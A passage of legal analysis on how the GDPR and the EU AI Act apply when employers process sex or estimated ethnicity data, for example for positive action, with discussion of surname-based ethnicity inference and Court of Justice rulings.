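If group B is women, neither Article 9 nor Article 4a restricts the use of data on sex. Sex is not a special category under the GDPR, and the AI Act uses the GDPR's definition, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The employer still needs an ordinary legal ground and a clear purpose, and may use only the data that purpose requires. Ruohonen thinks a legal obligation may well serve as the ground, since discrimination law covers sex. Many employers will already have this data.

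Measure 3 is therefore much easier to carry out, but no easier to justify as positive action, however lawfully the employer obtained the data.

The saving clause can still require an employer to process sensitive data. If an employer prefers women when candidates are equally qualified but lets a man's disability override that preference, it has to process his health data, which requires an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR.

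### Estimating ethnicity instead of asking

US federal law has no general ban on processing sensitive data like the one in Article 9 of the GDPR. American organisations that lack data on race, including lenders and Meta, often estimate it from surnames and postcodes. An analyst can then count an applicant with an 80% probability of being Black as 0.8 of a Black applicant, and add up these fractions to estimate each group's pass rate.

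A European employer probably cannot avoid Article 9 this way, because the ban covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, not just answers to a direct question. In *OT* (2022), the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's spouse or partner involved special category data, because the name could indirectly reveal sexual orientation. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) also favours a broad reading under the GDPR's predecessor.

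When an employer uses software to estimate each person's ethnicity from their surname, it is safer to treat the estimates as sensitive data and meet the conditions of Article 4a, although the exact boundary is unsettled. The argument against this is that a probability reveals very little, and that if a surname were sensitive merely because it hints at someone's origins, every staff list would fall under Article 9. That is a fair point about names that an employer uses only as names, but it is less convincing when the employer uses them to assign each person an ethnicity.

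Estimates of race or ethnicity are also less useful in Europe. The Court of Justice held in *Jyske Finans* (2017) that no single criterion can establish ethnic origin, and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. The American method depends on official tables of race by surname and area, which countries such as France and Germany do not compile. Applicants also lose the chance to refuse to disclose their ethnicity when it is estimated, though they are spared an awkward question.
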